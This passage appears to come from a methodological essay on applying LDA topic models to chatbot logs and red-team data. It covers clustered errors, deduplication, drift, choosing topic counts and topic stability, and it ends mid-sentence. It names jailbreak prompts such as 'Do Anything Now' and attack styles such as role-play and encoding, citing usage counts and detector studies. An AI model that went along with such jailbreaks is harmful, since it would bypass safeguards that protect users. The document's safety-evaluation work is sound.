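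Ganguli and colleagues repeated their comparison of models in that collection while allowing for prolific workers and differences in skill, and their main results held. They had assigned workers to models at random, which makes that comparison more reliable but doesn't help support a claim that a certain kind of attack makes up 12% of all attacks. That figure depends heavily on what a few dozen people liked to try.

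Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a calculation that needs neither equal sizes nor a guess at ρ. It is for test questions that come in groups, but it works equally well for a topic's average share. Let s be the topic's share in one conversation, s̄ the average over all n conversations, and SE₀ the ordinary standard error. The clustered standard error is

√( SE₀² + (1/n²) ∑ₓ ∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ≠ᵢ (sᵢₓ − s̄)(sⱼₓ − s̄) )

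The sums cover every user x and every pair of different conversations i and j by that user. When both conversations are above average, or both are below, the product of their deviations from the average is positive and the error grows.

The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34, about what 1,000 independent questions would give.

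Clustered standard errors, however, need many clusters to be reliable. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values of language models, cites a minimum of about 50, below which the errors tend to be too small. A red-team exercise with 12 testers has only 12 clusters, even if the testers write thousands of prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes similar failures on small datasets and proposes a Bayesian model of the groups as an alternative.

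### Deleting, capping and resampling

Removing near-duplicates is the natural first step. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this before using WildChat to train a model that imitates users. They counted seven-word sequences in opening prompts, read the most frequent ones, and removed the templates they recognised. This reduced the number of English conversations from 478,498 to 384,336; a single template accounted for 81,196 conversations.

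Deduplication can remove failures because similar prompts can get very different replies. The invented prompts about rice and roses in the first section came from one template, but the model ignored a length limit in one and made up a book in the other. Deduplication would delete one of these failures. It would be better to remove copies only from the text used to fit LDA and keep every reply for review.

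The copied prompts are still useful because they show how often the model fails on the same request. In an example from Miller's analysis of repeated answers, where answers are right or wrong and question difficulty is evenly spread, a second answer to each question reduces the variance of the average score by a third. More answers can't reduce it by more than two-thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Likewise, 80,000 replies to one template can give a precise failure rate for that template, but they don't show the rate for other prompts.

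A near-duplicate threshold used for news articles may be too low for short prompts. Schofield and colleagues removed news documents that shared more than 70% of their words with a longer one. Changing "dragon" to "griffin" in the earlier nine-token prompt leaves eight tokens the same, so a similar rule would probably discard a separate request. Matching long sequences of words is safer for short prompts, but it misses templates that users have reworded.

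Capping the number of documents from each user limits the influence of prolific people even when they never copy anything. In the Anthropic collection, a cap of 20 attacks per worker would leave at most 6,480 attacks, including 1,000 from the 50 most prolific workers. LDA would be much less likely to learn those workers' habits, but the cap would also discard more than four-fifths of the collection, probably including some rare failures. Since LDA can estimate topic shares for new documents, an analyst can fit the topics to the capped sample and then apply them to the whole collection.

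Capping the number of conversations per user also changes what a topic's percentage measures. Without a cap, it is the topic's share of conversations, and a strict cap brings it closer to the topic's share of users. If one company's script triggers 10,000 wrongful refusals, they are common when counted by conversation but rare when counted by user, so a developer would want both figures.

To get a realistic margin of error without deleting anything, the analyst can resample by user. For a log with 500 users, the software draws 500 users at random, allowing repeats, and takes all of each user's conversations. It then recalculates the topic's frequency and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the frequency depends on which users happened to be in the log. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a function that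 resamples whole groups this way.

Resampling doesn't improve the topics. It also treats users as independent, which they aren't if hundreds of them pasted in the same template. In that case, it makes sense to resample by template as well and report the wider interval.

Another option is to build the user into the model. In the author-topic model, each author has a set of topic shares, and every word comes from a topic drawn from its author's shares. If each prompt has one author, this amounts to joining all of a user's prompts into one document. The more flexible structural topic model lets topic shares depend on recorded facts about a document, such as the type of user, and can also let those facts affect which words a topic uses.

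Both are good for studying how users differ, but Thompson and Mimno point out that models of this kind aim to tie topics more closely to facts about the user. Someone looking for failures that cut across users wants topics that depend less on those facts. The structural model could still help the analyst compare how often a topic comes up in a few broad groups, such as scripts and people typing by hand. It would not work with a separate setting for each of 200,000 addresses, because most of them have only a handful of prompts.

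### When the copying is worth studying

Sometimes an analyst should count the copies instead of correcting for them. People share jailbreaks that work, or that they have heard work, much as players copied successful attacks in Tensor Trust. Zhao and colleagues found many prompts in WildChat that exactly matched jailbreaks circulating online, and counted the uses and users of the seven most prominent.

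The most used jailbreak prompt, "Narotica", appeared in 3,903 conversations but came from only 211 users. "Do Anything Now" appeared in 2,337 conversations and came from 531 users, so which is more popular depends on whether one counts conversations or users. Automatic filters flagged 62% of replies to "Narotica" as toxic, compared with 16% for "Do Anything Now". This is an imperfect measure of whether a jailbreak worked, because a filter for toxic language could miss a polite and accurate answer to a dangerous question.

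Keeping only one copy of each of these prompts would have erased all of this. But a count of long repeated sequences can find exact copies without LDA, and it keeps each one separate. The analyst can then compare the replies to each prompt to see where the model's behaviour varies for the same request.

Repetition by one person can be informative too. Someone who sends the same prompt five times in ten minutes may be running a script or may keep getting a bad answer, and the five replies will often show which.

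## What happens when users, attacks and the model change over time?

LDA ignores dates as well as word order, and fits one set of topics to the whole log. *Dynamic Topic Models* (Blei and Lafferty, 2006) explains why fixed topics are a poor assumption for many collections. Two articles in the journal *Science* may both be about the brain, but neuroscience was very different in 1903 and 1991. A chatbot can change much faster, within an afternoon, when its developer releases a new version.

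Suppose that a topic led by "code", "error" and "sorry" grows from 2% of a log in March to 6% in April. A safety team might conclude that the chatbot has become worse at coding. But at least four kinds of change could produce this increase:

- Who is asking. A university gives accounts to all its students, and many of them are learning to program.
- What they ask. The same users have a software deadline in April and paste in more code.
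- How the model responds. An update, or a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), makes the chatbot apologise more.
- What the company logs or flags. In April, it starts adding conversations from its coding tool to the log.

You can't separate these explanations by fitting a single model to both months. Even if the chat model did change, more apologies might be an improvement, since the old version may have made the same mistakes without admitting them.

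### How much do users and their requests change?

Users, attacks and models change a lot, sometimes within days. Anthropic (2026) compared conversations with its chatbot Claude from November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on the Claude website, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The company attributes some of the fall in coursework to winter breaks, and says that a rise in signups brought in more casual users. The comparison therefore reflects both seasonal changes in what people ask and a change in the user population.

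Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Questions about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on April 16. A developer who released a new model that day would have seen the tax topic shrink for reasons unrelated to the release.

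Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot data include both a daily sample of all conversations and the full histories of individual users, which helps separate changes in who is asking from changes in what they ask. In the daily samples, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks between April and September 2024, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that changes in the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individual users, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones.

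OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts every kind of task a person has tried so far, so the count can't fall. It reports that people had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up, which seems to suggest the opposite, but someone who makes one picture and then goes back to drafting emails still adds to the count.

Differences between groups of users can also be larger than differences between dates. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) divided WildChat's English prompts into 12 periods and, separately, by location, then compared the groups using MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is closer to 0 when two collections differ more. The score averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, but only 0.05 between places such as California and Tokyo. A few heavy users in each place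 may explain some of the gap between places, but a sudden influx of users from one city could still change a log's topics more than months of gradual drift.

### When the log or the labels change

People can also move to a product that the log doesn't cover. According to Anthropic, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on the Claude website between August 2025 and February 2026, but rose by 14% in requests from developers' own programs. Someone with only the website's log would see coding decline. Counting the programs' requests would overstate the number of coding jobs, because Anthropic's coding tool splits a job into many small requests that each count as a separate task.

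Outcome labels can be just as misleading. A language model marked more tasks as complete over time in both Copilot and WildChat, but this may be largely because users arrived with clearer requests, not because the chatbots improved. When people checked WildChat conversations marked incomplete, many had no concrete task, such as those in which the user only said "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat the label as a rough measure of how concrete the task was.

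The most direct way to look for a change in the model is to keep sending it the same prompts. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports such a test from the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. For most of the chatbots, scores for presidential actions differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more after 25 days than after one. Mistral's drift reached 1.0 point because its system had changed. Responses to identical prompts can also change when the model hasn't, because some chatbots search the web and the news changes.

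### More coding failures from an unchanged model

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests a month and fails on 2% of each kind. Coding requests then grow from 10% to 30% of its traffic.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding requests | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Failed coding requests | 200 | 600 |
| Other requests | 90,000 | 70,000 |
| Other failed requests | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| Coding's share of all failures | 10% | 30% |
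| Failure rate for coding | 2% | 2% |

If coding requests grow from 10,000 to 30,000 and the model still fails on 2% of them, coding failures rise from 200 to 600. An analyst who fits LDA only to the failed conversations will see the coding topic roughly triple, although the model hasn't changed. Dividing the failures by the number of requests of the same kind shows that the failure rate is the same, but the analyst needs to count the successful conversations too.

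The overall failure rate can also be misleading if some kinds of request are harder than others. If coding fails 4% of the time and everything else fails 1% of the time, the same change in traffic raises the overall rate from 1.3% to 1.9%. The analyst can correct for this by applying each month's failure rates to the same mix of requests. Using the original mix gives 1.3% in both months.

Anthropic's data contain a similar effect, but between groups of users rather than between dates. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap shrank to about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, so part of it came from differences in the tasks the two groups chose. After further adjustments for the model, the type of use and the country, it was about 4 points.

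The analyst should sort requests by type using the prompt alone. If the topics come from whole conversations and the model begins refusing to write code, its apologies may move those conversations out of the coding topic, and the refusals would then be missing from that topic's failures.

The categories also have to be narrow enough that the requests in each stay similar over time. If coding requests change from short scripts to entire apps, their failure rate may rise even though the model is the same. But very narrow categories contain few failures. At a failure rate of 2%, a category with 50 requests a month averages one failure a month.

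### Testers follow what works

In red-teaming, the traffic also depends on the model's past behaviour. Testers repeat attacks that work and drop them once the developer has fixed the weaknesses they used. This is one reason strategies came in waves in Tensor Trust.

Suppose testers make 100 role-play attacks in one week and 40 succeed. The developer then trains the model to resist role-play. The next week, testers try role-play only 10 times and succeed once, but they also send 90 encoded requests, of which 36 succeed. The overall success rate has fallen only from 40% to 37%, although the rate for role-play has fallen from 40% to 10%. Encoded requests now account for 36 of the 37 successes and look like a new weakness.

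Dividing by attempts helps with role-play, although 10 attempts are too few for a precise rate. It can't show whether the old model was already vulnerable to encoding, because nobody tried encoding attacks on that model. The developer can find out by running both weeks' attacks against both versions of the model.

Detectors also become less reliable as attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month initially missed 0.2% of the jailbreaks, but this rose to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it every week on its own labels largely solved the problem, which suggests the attacks changed gradually.

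However, about 3,000 of the jailbreaks formed a simulated series. The researchers drew ten a day from 76 prompts on a jailbreak-sharing website, using votes to estimate which ones people were likely to try. The study is good evidence that a detector can go out of date, but weaker evidence of how fast real attackers change their methods.

### Fitting each period separately

The simplest way to let topics change is to fit LDA separately to each period, as in the student project that divided WildChat into 17 segments. This can handle a sudden model release well if the analyst starts a new period on the release date. Otherwise, one fit will mix conversations from the old and new models.

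Topics from models fitted separately each month are hard to match, because topic 7 in March may be unrelated to topic 7 in April. An analyst can measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between every March topic and every April topic, then choose the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total divergence. With 50 topics in each month, this takes 2,500 comparisons.

One-to-one matching pairs every topic with another, even if none is suitable. If LDA finds a single coding topic in March but separate topics for Python and web pages in April, one of the April topics has to be paired with a different March topic. The analyst could leave it unmatched when the divergence is too large, but then it would look new. Deng and colleagues' apparent shift from the war in Ukraine to football also depended on matching two topics with little in common.

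Some differences between months come from chance alone. To estimate how large these are, the analyst can split March's conversations randomly in half, fit LDA to each half, and match the topics. Differences between March and April are worth investigating only if they are clearly larger than those between the two halves.

Matching each month's topics to the previous month's can link different subjects if the topics drift slowly. Each match may be close, yet by December the chain may have led from recipes to diet plans to medical advice. A model fitted to a single month also has less text to learn from, so a rare failure may never get its own topic.

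### Letting the topics drift

The dynamic topic model avoids matching by linking each topic to its own earlier version. Blei and Lafferty divide the collection into periods and give every word a score in every topic. Let xₜ(w) be the score of word w in a given topic during period t. In the simplest version, the score follows a random walk:

xₜ(w) = xₜ₋₁(w) + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²)

Each new score is the old one plus a random step, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The model then converts the scores into probabilities:

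φₜ(w) = exp(xₜ(w)) / ∑ᵥ exp(xₜ(v))

The topic model adds random steps to scores because adding them directly to the probabilities could make some probabilities negative or stop the probabilities from adding up to 1. In the full model, the typical topic shares also follow a random walk.

The value of σ determines how quickly a topic can change. With σ at 0.1 and monthly periods, a typical step changes a word's probability by about 10% if the denominator stays about the same. For a word to become ten times as likely in one month, its score has to rise by 2.3, which is 23 times the typical step. The model therefore tends to spread a sudden change over several months unless the evidence for a jump is very strong. A σ of 1 would make such a jump plausible but would also let the topics follow random noise.

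Later conversations also affect the estimates for earlier months. In one of Blei and Lafferty's fitting methods, the final March estimate is a weighted average of the estimate from data up to March and the final April estimate. The two get equal weight if the variance of the first equals the variance the model assumes for one month's change. A change caused by a release on April 1 can therefore seem to start in March. Blei and Lafferty also offer a wavelet method that can follow sharp peaks more closely. In a test on single words, it separated two spikes in mentions of "Einstein" during the 1920s.

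"Dynamic Topic Models" tested its model on 30,000 articles from *Science*, 250 from each year, using 20 topics. The model predicted the next year's articles better than ordinary LDA, whether LDA used all the previous years or only the latest one. But a scientific journal changes gradually over a century, so a random walk suits it much better than it suits a chatbot with frequent releases.

*Scalable Generalized Dynamic Topic Models* (2018) extends the method to other patterns of change and finds topics confined to short periods in news articles and State of the Union speeches. This may help find a jailbreak that is popular for three weeks. But a change in a topic's words doesn't reveal its cause. The chat model may be replying differently, or new users may be phrasing the same requests in their own way.

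### Updating topics as conversations arrive

Online LDA is designed for collections that are too large to process repeatedly. Hoffman, Blei and Bach, in *Online Learning for Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, process documents in small batches and can discard each batch after one look. After batch t, the software estimates what the topics would be if the whole collection resembled that batch. It then takes a weighted average:

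new topics = (1 − ρₜ) × old topics + ρₜ × estimate from the batch

Here "topics" means the word counts behind each list, before the software converts them into probabilities. The weight, or learning rate, is

ρₜ = (τ₀ + t)^−κ

A larger τ₀ reduces the influence of the early batches, and κ controls how fast the weight given to each new batch shrinks. With batches of 64 documents, the best settings on both test collections were a κ of 0.7 and a τ₀ of 1,024. With these settings, the first batch has a weight of about 0.8%, and a batch that arrives after 100,000 others has a weight of about 0.03%.

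Because the learning rate shrinks over time, a late model release is hard to detect. Near the start, about 6,000 new conversations are enough to supply half the weight in the topics, but after 100,000 batches it takes about 142,000. The topics also fall further behind when the data drifts slowly.

Shrinking the steps over time makes sense if the documents keep coming from one fixed population, as Hoffman and colleagues assume in their proof that the method converges. Old conversations are then as informative as new ones, and smaller steps help average out the noise. A deployment log violates this assumption whenever its users or its model change.

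The topic model adapts faster with a constant learning rate. At a rate of 1%, the latest 69 batches supply half the weight, however old the log is. But old topics lose weight just as quickly, so the tax topic could fade before the next April. Other versions raise the rate again when the data change.

### A new failure in an old topic

Topic shares must add up to 1, so LDA has to assign a new kind of conversation to the topics it already has. Suppose an update makes a chatbot add invented court cases to its advice for tenants. Words such as "court", "judge" and "appeal" already belong to a law topic. If the analyst keeps the old topics, the new failure will make the law topic larger. Online LDA will also adjust that topic's word list slightly, and the dynamic topic model may show the topic drifting towards court cases. Separate fits could give the invented cases their own topic if there are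 enough of them, but the matching step might pair it with the old law topic. In any of these charts, the failure could look like growing interest in the law.

The dynamic topic model can't add a topic partway through, because the number of topics, K, is the same in every period. Blei and Lafferty leave topics that appear or disappear to future work.

One check is to measure the perplexity of each new week's conversations using topics from an earlier period, then read the conversations that the old topics predict worst. This could catch a new encoding or an unfamiliar refusal phrase, but it could easily miss the invented cases, since they use ordinary legal vocabulary. Comparing the prompts with the replies would work better for those cases. If legal words become more common in the replies but not in the prompts, the chatbot has probably changed.

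A staged release gives stronger evidence. If the developer releases the new version to a random half of users for a week, both versions receive a similar mix of users and requests. If both are also logged and filtered in the same way, a clear increase in mentions of court cases under the new version would point to the update. Someone would still have to check whether the cases exist.

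## How many topics are there, and would a second run find the same ones?

The analyst chooses the number of topics, K, that LDA returns. If K is 50, LDA produces 50 topics whether the chatbot has three failure modes or three hundred, so the topic count doesn't measure how many failure modes there are. Toyer and colleagues asked for 100 topics and ended up with 16 after dropping some and merging others by hand.

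Some values of K still give more useful topics than others, and analysts usually choose between them by perplexity, coherence, diversity or stability.

### Four ways to choose K

Perplexity scores LDA on documents held back from the fitting. *Nonparametric Bayesian Topic Modelling with the Hierarchical Pitman-Yor Processes* (2016) gives the usual formula, which for N held-back tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) ∑ₙ log p(wₙ) )

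A perplexity of 1,000 means that the model predicts about as well as if it were choosing among 1,000 equally likely words each time.

Perplexity usually favours more topics. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues fitted LDA to *New York Times* articles, and their scores correspond to perplexities of about 1,510 with 50 topics, 1,450 with 100 and 1,400 with 150. *Word burstiness, topic models, and perplexity* reports that most topic models behave this way, so there is no natural point at which to stop adding topics. Doyle and Elkan's burstiness model was an exception, fitting one collection better with 40 topics than with 20 or 60. If the best K is the largest one the analyst tried, as it may have been for the 109 health prompts, the search should have included larger values.

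Coherence measures whether a topic's leading words tend to occur together. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, describe the standard version, normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For words a and b, it is

NPMI(a, b) = log[ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] / −log P(a, b)

P(a, b) is the probability that both words appear in the same stretch of text, often ten words long. If "dragon" and "castle" each appear in 1% of stretches and appear together in 0.5%, their NPMI is about 0.74. NPMI is 0 for words that appear independently of each other and 1 for words that only appear together.

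Diversity is the number of different words in the topics' lists of leading words, divided by the total number of words listed. Twenty topics with ten leading words each list 200 words in total, so if 150 of those words are different, diversity is 0.75. Stability is how similar the topics from one run of LDA are to those from another run with a different random start.

Diversity and stability aren't enough to choose K. With K set to 1, the only topic is the log's overall word frequencies. Its diversity is a perfect 1 and every run produces it, but it gives no information about failures.

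| Measure | What it rewards | How it can mislead in a chat log |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Predicting the words of unseen documents | Copies of one template in both the training and test sets make prediction look easy |
| Coherence | Leading words that occur together | The words of a copied template score close to 1 |
| Diversity | Different leading words in each topic | Two failures that both involve "sorry" count as overlap |
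| Stability | Similar topics from a new random start | A heavily used template can recur in every run |

These measures often disagree. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) fitted LDA 50 times at each K from 13 to 28 on over 18,000 posts from 20 online discussion groups. The leading words were most stable near 20 topics, but the full word distributions were most stable at 13, the smallest K tested. Coherence kept rising beyond 20 before levelling off. Even 20 isn't strictly the right number, since one discussion group can cover several topics.

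In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) weighed stability, coherence and diversity together to choose the number of topics. Shen applied LDA to 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles that mentioned both AI and risk, trying 16 values of K from 10 to 40 with five random starts each. Stability was highest at 18 topics. Coherence was highest at 24, but only by 0.004, and diversity was clearly better at 18, so Shen chose 18.

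This is a sensible choice, but it didn't produce 18 kinds of AI risk. One topic mixed jobs with healthcare, and another mixed data centres with drugs and patients. Shen then read 20 leading articles from each topic and dropped the four topics in which fewer than five articles were about harm from AI. A topic could therefore stay even if 15 of its 20 articles were about something else. That may be acceptable for a news index, but a developer counting failures would want a much stricter rule.

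### Why two runs differ

Some differences between runs are harmless because topic numbers are arbitrary, so two runs can find the same topics and number them differently. Ten topics can be numbered in 3,628,800 ways, and LDA gives each numbering the same probability. But an analyst who averages "topic 7" over several runs without first matching the topics may combine a topic about refusals with one about recipes.

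Two runs can also find different topics. Suppose a log contains equal amounts of recipes, code and poems, and K is 2. LDA could merge any two of these, and all three solutions might fit about equally well. Once a run has merged recipes with poems, it would have to reassign thousands of tokens to reach another solution. Gibbs sampling reassigns them one at a time, and most of the early changes would make the fit worse, so the run tends to keep that merge.

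Solutions like these are local optima, meaning that no small change improves them even if a better solution exists. *Computer-Assisted Text Analysis for Social Science* (2018), a survey, points out that fitting a topic model is NP-hard, so no known method can efficiently find the best solution in every case. Different starting points can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same log.

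### Counting the topics that come back

An analyst can find out which topics depend on the random start as follows:

1. Fit LDA to the same documents 20 times with the same K, changing only the random seed.
2. Pick one run as the reference, and pair its topics one to one with those of a second run, in the same way as topics from different months. A simple score to maximise is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words that two top-ten lists share, divided by the number of different words in the two lists combined.
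3. Count a reference topic as recurring if its similarity to its partner passes a threshold chosen in advance.
4. Repeat this for the other 18 runs, and report how often each topic recurred.

Two ten-word lists that share seven words contain 13 different words, so their similarity is 7/13, or 0.54. With six shared words it is 6/14, or 0.43, so a threshold of 0.5 requires at least seven. The report might then state that 34 of the 50 topics recurred in at least 18 of the 19 other runs, and that the refusal topic recurred in all 19. An average over all the topics would be less useful because it could hide a refusal topic that appeared only twice.

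The result depends on the reference run, which may be unusual. *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability* (2020) recommends using the run with the highest average similarity to the others, and Shen chose among the five random starts this way. *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs* (2018) uses no reference run. It describes fitting 20 topics 20 times to 270,000 short descriptions of changes to the Firefox browser's code, sorting the resulting 400 topics into 20 clusters, and scoring how alike the topics in each cluster are.

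Changing the seed tests only whether LDA finds the same topics in the same data. An analyst should also refit LDA to random halves of the users, because a topic about one person's cat may appear with every seed but disappear when that person is left out.

A topic that recurs in every run may still be wrong. Magsarjav and colleagues tested this with artificial collections, each with 1,000 documents generated from ten known topics. For every type of topic they tried, they fitted LDA 50 times to each of 50 collections, using the correct K. In most cases, the runs resembled one another more than they resembled the true topics. LDA did recover the leading words when the topics shared no words, but each of those topics gave 100 words equal probability, so it had no real top ten.

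If a topic appears in only 2 of 20 runs, I would not report how common it is. I would still read its conversations, because a rare failure may not have enough text to form a topic in every run.

### Can people make sense of the topics?

Chang and colleagues tested topics by asking people to find an intruder. Each worker saw a topic's five most probable words, mixed with one that was improbable in that topic but common in another. "Apple" is easy to spot among farm animals and pets. But in one LDA topic about legislation, seven of the eight workers picked "taxis", which was one of the topic's five most probable words. In a second task, workers saw the start of a document with four topics and had to pick the topic that didn't belong.

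The study compared LDA with two similar models on news and Wikipedia articles, using 50, 100 and 150 topics. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to appear together, usually predicted unseen text best but generally did worst on the human tasks. Overall, models that predicted better tended to produce topics whose intruders were harder to find. This is good evidence against using perplexity to judge whether topics are readable, but weaker evidence against a large K, because LDA's scores on the second task hardly changed with the number of topics.

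Researchers then turned to automatic coherence, which had agreed with human judgements in early tests. By 2021, they were relying on it too much. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on neural topic models. All 40 claimed better coherence than earlier models, and none included a systematic human evaluation. In a new comparison of LDA with two neural models, one neural model had clearly the best NPMI scores. People found intruders more easily in that model's topics but gave LDA's topics higher ratings. Even the best automatic measures showed a difference between sets of topics about a fifth of the time when human scores showed none.

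That study also found a problem with the human tests. Only 23% of workers found the intruder in a topic containing "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", though the topic makes sense to anyone who knows that the newspaper prints property listings. Workers would probably miss the intruder in the rare-token topic from Tensor Trust too, so someone looking for failures should read a few conversations from an unreadable topic before discarding it.

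Specialised text causes similar difficulties. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, collected nearly 4,000 judgements from ten philosophy students on topics from philosophy of science journals. Coherence and intruder detection didn't always agree. In a new task, students decided whether eight words came from one topic or two similar ones, and the results seemed to follow diversity reasonably well. An analyst could use this task to check whether readers can tell a topic about refusals from one about hedging.

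Testing topics on whole documents is closer to how a safety team would use them. In *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025), people read seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic, wrote a label for it, and then scored how well seven more documents fitted that label. LDA did at least as well as two newer models, and the best language models did the task about as well as a typical human annotator. On a scale that works like kappa, people's agreement about LDA's topics was 0.71 for Wikipedia articles but only 0.31 for summaries of US bills, which are more specialised. Annotators could easily find chat logs as difficult as the bills.

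Language models are less convincing judges of topics when they see only the topics' words. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo's coherence ratings missed subtleties in how people interpreted topics, though newer models may do better. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) instead gives GPT-4.1 a document and asks which of two models' topics describe it better, and the resulting rankings agreed strongly with people's. This could help an analyst choose between a 25-topic model and a 50-topic one, but a judge asked which topic better describes a conversation may well prefer an accurate topic about tax to a vague one about the chatbot's mistake.

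### Do the words still depend on the document?

Mimno and Blei (2011), in *Bayesian Checking for Topic Models*, proposed a check that looks for variation hidden inside a topic. LDA assumes that once we know a token's topic, knowing which document it came from tells us nothing more about which word it is. The check measures how far this is from true, using the mutual information between words and documents within topic k:

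MI(k) = ∑ P(w, d | k) log₂[ P(w, d | k) / (P(w | k) P(d | k)) ]

A topic about pets might have 200 tokens, 100 from each of two conversations. If one conversation's tokens are all "cat" and the other's are all "dog", the mutual information between word and conversation is 1 bit, because the conversation determines the word. It is 0 if each conversation has 50 tokens of each word.

Chance alone usually makes the mutual information greater than 0, so the software compares it with values from simulated data. For each simulation, it keeps the number of tokens that each document has in the topic, redraws the words from the topic's overall frequencies, and recalculates the mutual information. It repeats this many times and reports how many standard deviations the real value is above the simulated average.

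Almost any topic will fail this check on single documents, because words are bursty. The check is more useful if the documents are first grouped, for example by user, template, month or chatbot version. In an earlier paper, *Measuring Confidence in Temporal Topic Models with Posterior Predictive Checks*, Mimno and Blei divided 543,112 speeches from the British House of Commons into 305 periods. One topic about ships failed, mainly because of the words "iron", "turret", "clads" and "wooden". The navy had changed from wooden ships to ironclads, and LDA had put both in one topic.

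The real values averaged 135 standard deviations above the simulated ones with 150 topics, and 26 with 1,500. Adding topics probably separated some of the changes, but part of the drop presumably comes from having fewer tokens in each topic, which makes any mismatch harder to detect. The mismatch can also be small even when the statistical evidence for it is overwhelming. With 300 topics, the simulated mutual information averaged 81% of the real value. So the check is better for deciding which topics to investigate than for choosing K.

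The check can also show which words to investigate. The documentation for the tidytopics software package applies it to State of the Union addresses grouped by president. In one topic, "panama", "canal" and "nicaragua" are concentrated in certain presidents' speeches, while "central" and "america" are spread more evenly. The documentation also reports much more mismatch for presidents than for random groups, but the size of that gap is unreliable because the code compares the random groups with simulations made for the presidents.

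For the chatbot that began inventing court cases after an update, an analyst could group the replies by version. If the law topic's uses of "court" and "judge" were concentrated in the new version's replies, the check would flag those words for someone to review.

### Are there separate groups to count?

Conversations may not fall into distinct groups, which would make K harder to choose. One analysis sorted about 440,000 opening prompts from WildChat into 60 clusters, but close reading suggested that the prompts varied gradually from practical to expressive. Some clusters looked tight only because a few heavy users had written much of the text.

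Failures can also vary by degree. A chatbot asked for a four-line poem might write five lines, nine or forty, and there's no obvious point at which a slip becomes a different failure. Dividing such a range into topics can still be useful, just as clothing sizes are useful although people's heights vary continuously, but the analyst has to choose how many topics to use.

More data may not settle the number either. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) studied models that assume each item comes from one group and each group's items follow a set shape, such as a bell curve. They proved that if the assumed shape is even slightly wrong, under mild conditions the probability the model gives to any particular number of groups falls to zero as the data grow, because the model keeps adding groups. If the analyst sets an upper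 limit, the estimate typically ends up at that limit.

Suppose the lengths of one group of conversations don't quite follow a bell curve, with a few more very long ones than expected. A single curve may fit 100 conversations well enough, but with a million the mismatch is obvious, and the model needs several curves to fit the lengths. An analyst could then mistake one group for several.

The theorem doesn't cover LDA, which mixes topics within each document. But LDA also assumes the wrong distribution of words in text because it ignores burstiness, so I expect it to behave similarly. This may be why the model that allowed for burstiness was the one with a natural best K.

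An analyst can test whether the best number of topics, K, depends on the size of the log by choosing K on a tenth of the log, then on half of it, then on all of it. If the best K keeps rising, it probably reflects the log's size as well as its contents. It then makes more sense to follow a finding across several values of K than to rely on one. If refusals form one topic at K = 25 and K = 50 but split by subject at K = 100, the analyst can report that the chatbot has a recurring vocabulary of refusal without claiming to know how many kinds of refusal there are.

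## Do topics follow the model's failures or the style of the prompts?

A topic can recur in every run and at several values of K and still describe only how people write their prompts. LDA fits topics that make the words in the documents probable, and the formula Blei and colleagues give for this probability has no term for success, harm or what the chatbot should have done. Separating a transcript with the right dose from one with the wrong dose therefore improves the fit no more than separating any other two transcripts that differ by one word.

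### Forty words against five

Suppose that half the prompts in a log are casual one-liners and half are numbered specifications. The chatbot fails in two ways, by overrunning a length limit or by inventing a source, and each failure is equally common in both styles. In every transcript, 40 tokens depend on the style, 5 depend on the failure, and the rest depend on neither. The two styles use different words, and so do the two failures. Each style or failure has the same number of words, all equally likely. For simplicity, each transcript has one topic, and K is 2.

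If LDA uses one topic for each style, each topic covers only one style's words, so those words are twice as probable as they would be in a topic that covered both. With 40 such tokens, the log-probability of the transcript rises by 40 ln 2, or 27.7 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If LDA uses one topic for each failure instead, only 5 tokens become twice as probable, and the gain is 5 ln 2, or 3.5 nats. Choosing between two topics lowers the log-probability by ln 2 either way, so it is still 24.3 nats higher when LDA splits by style, which makes each transcript about 34 billion times as probable as splitting by failure does.

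The leading words of the resulting topics would occur together, so coherence would be high, and almost every run would find the same topics. But each topic would contain the two failures in equal numbers, so knowing a transcript's topic wouldn't help predict how the chatbot failed.

Now suppose that style and failure agree in 75% of cases, with most casual prompts leading to overruns and most specifications leading to invented sources. The information that the topic carries about the failure is

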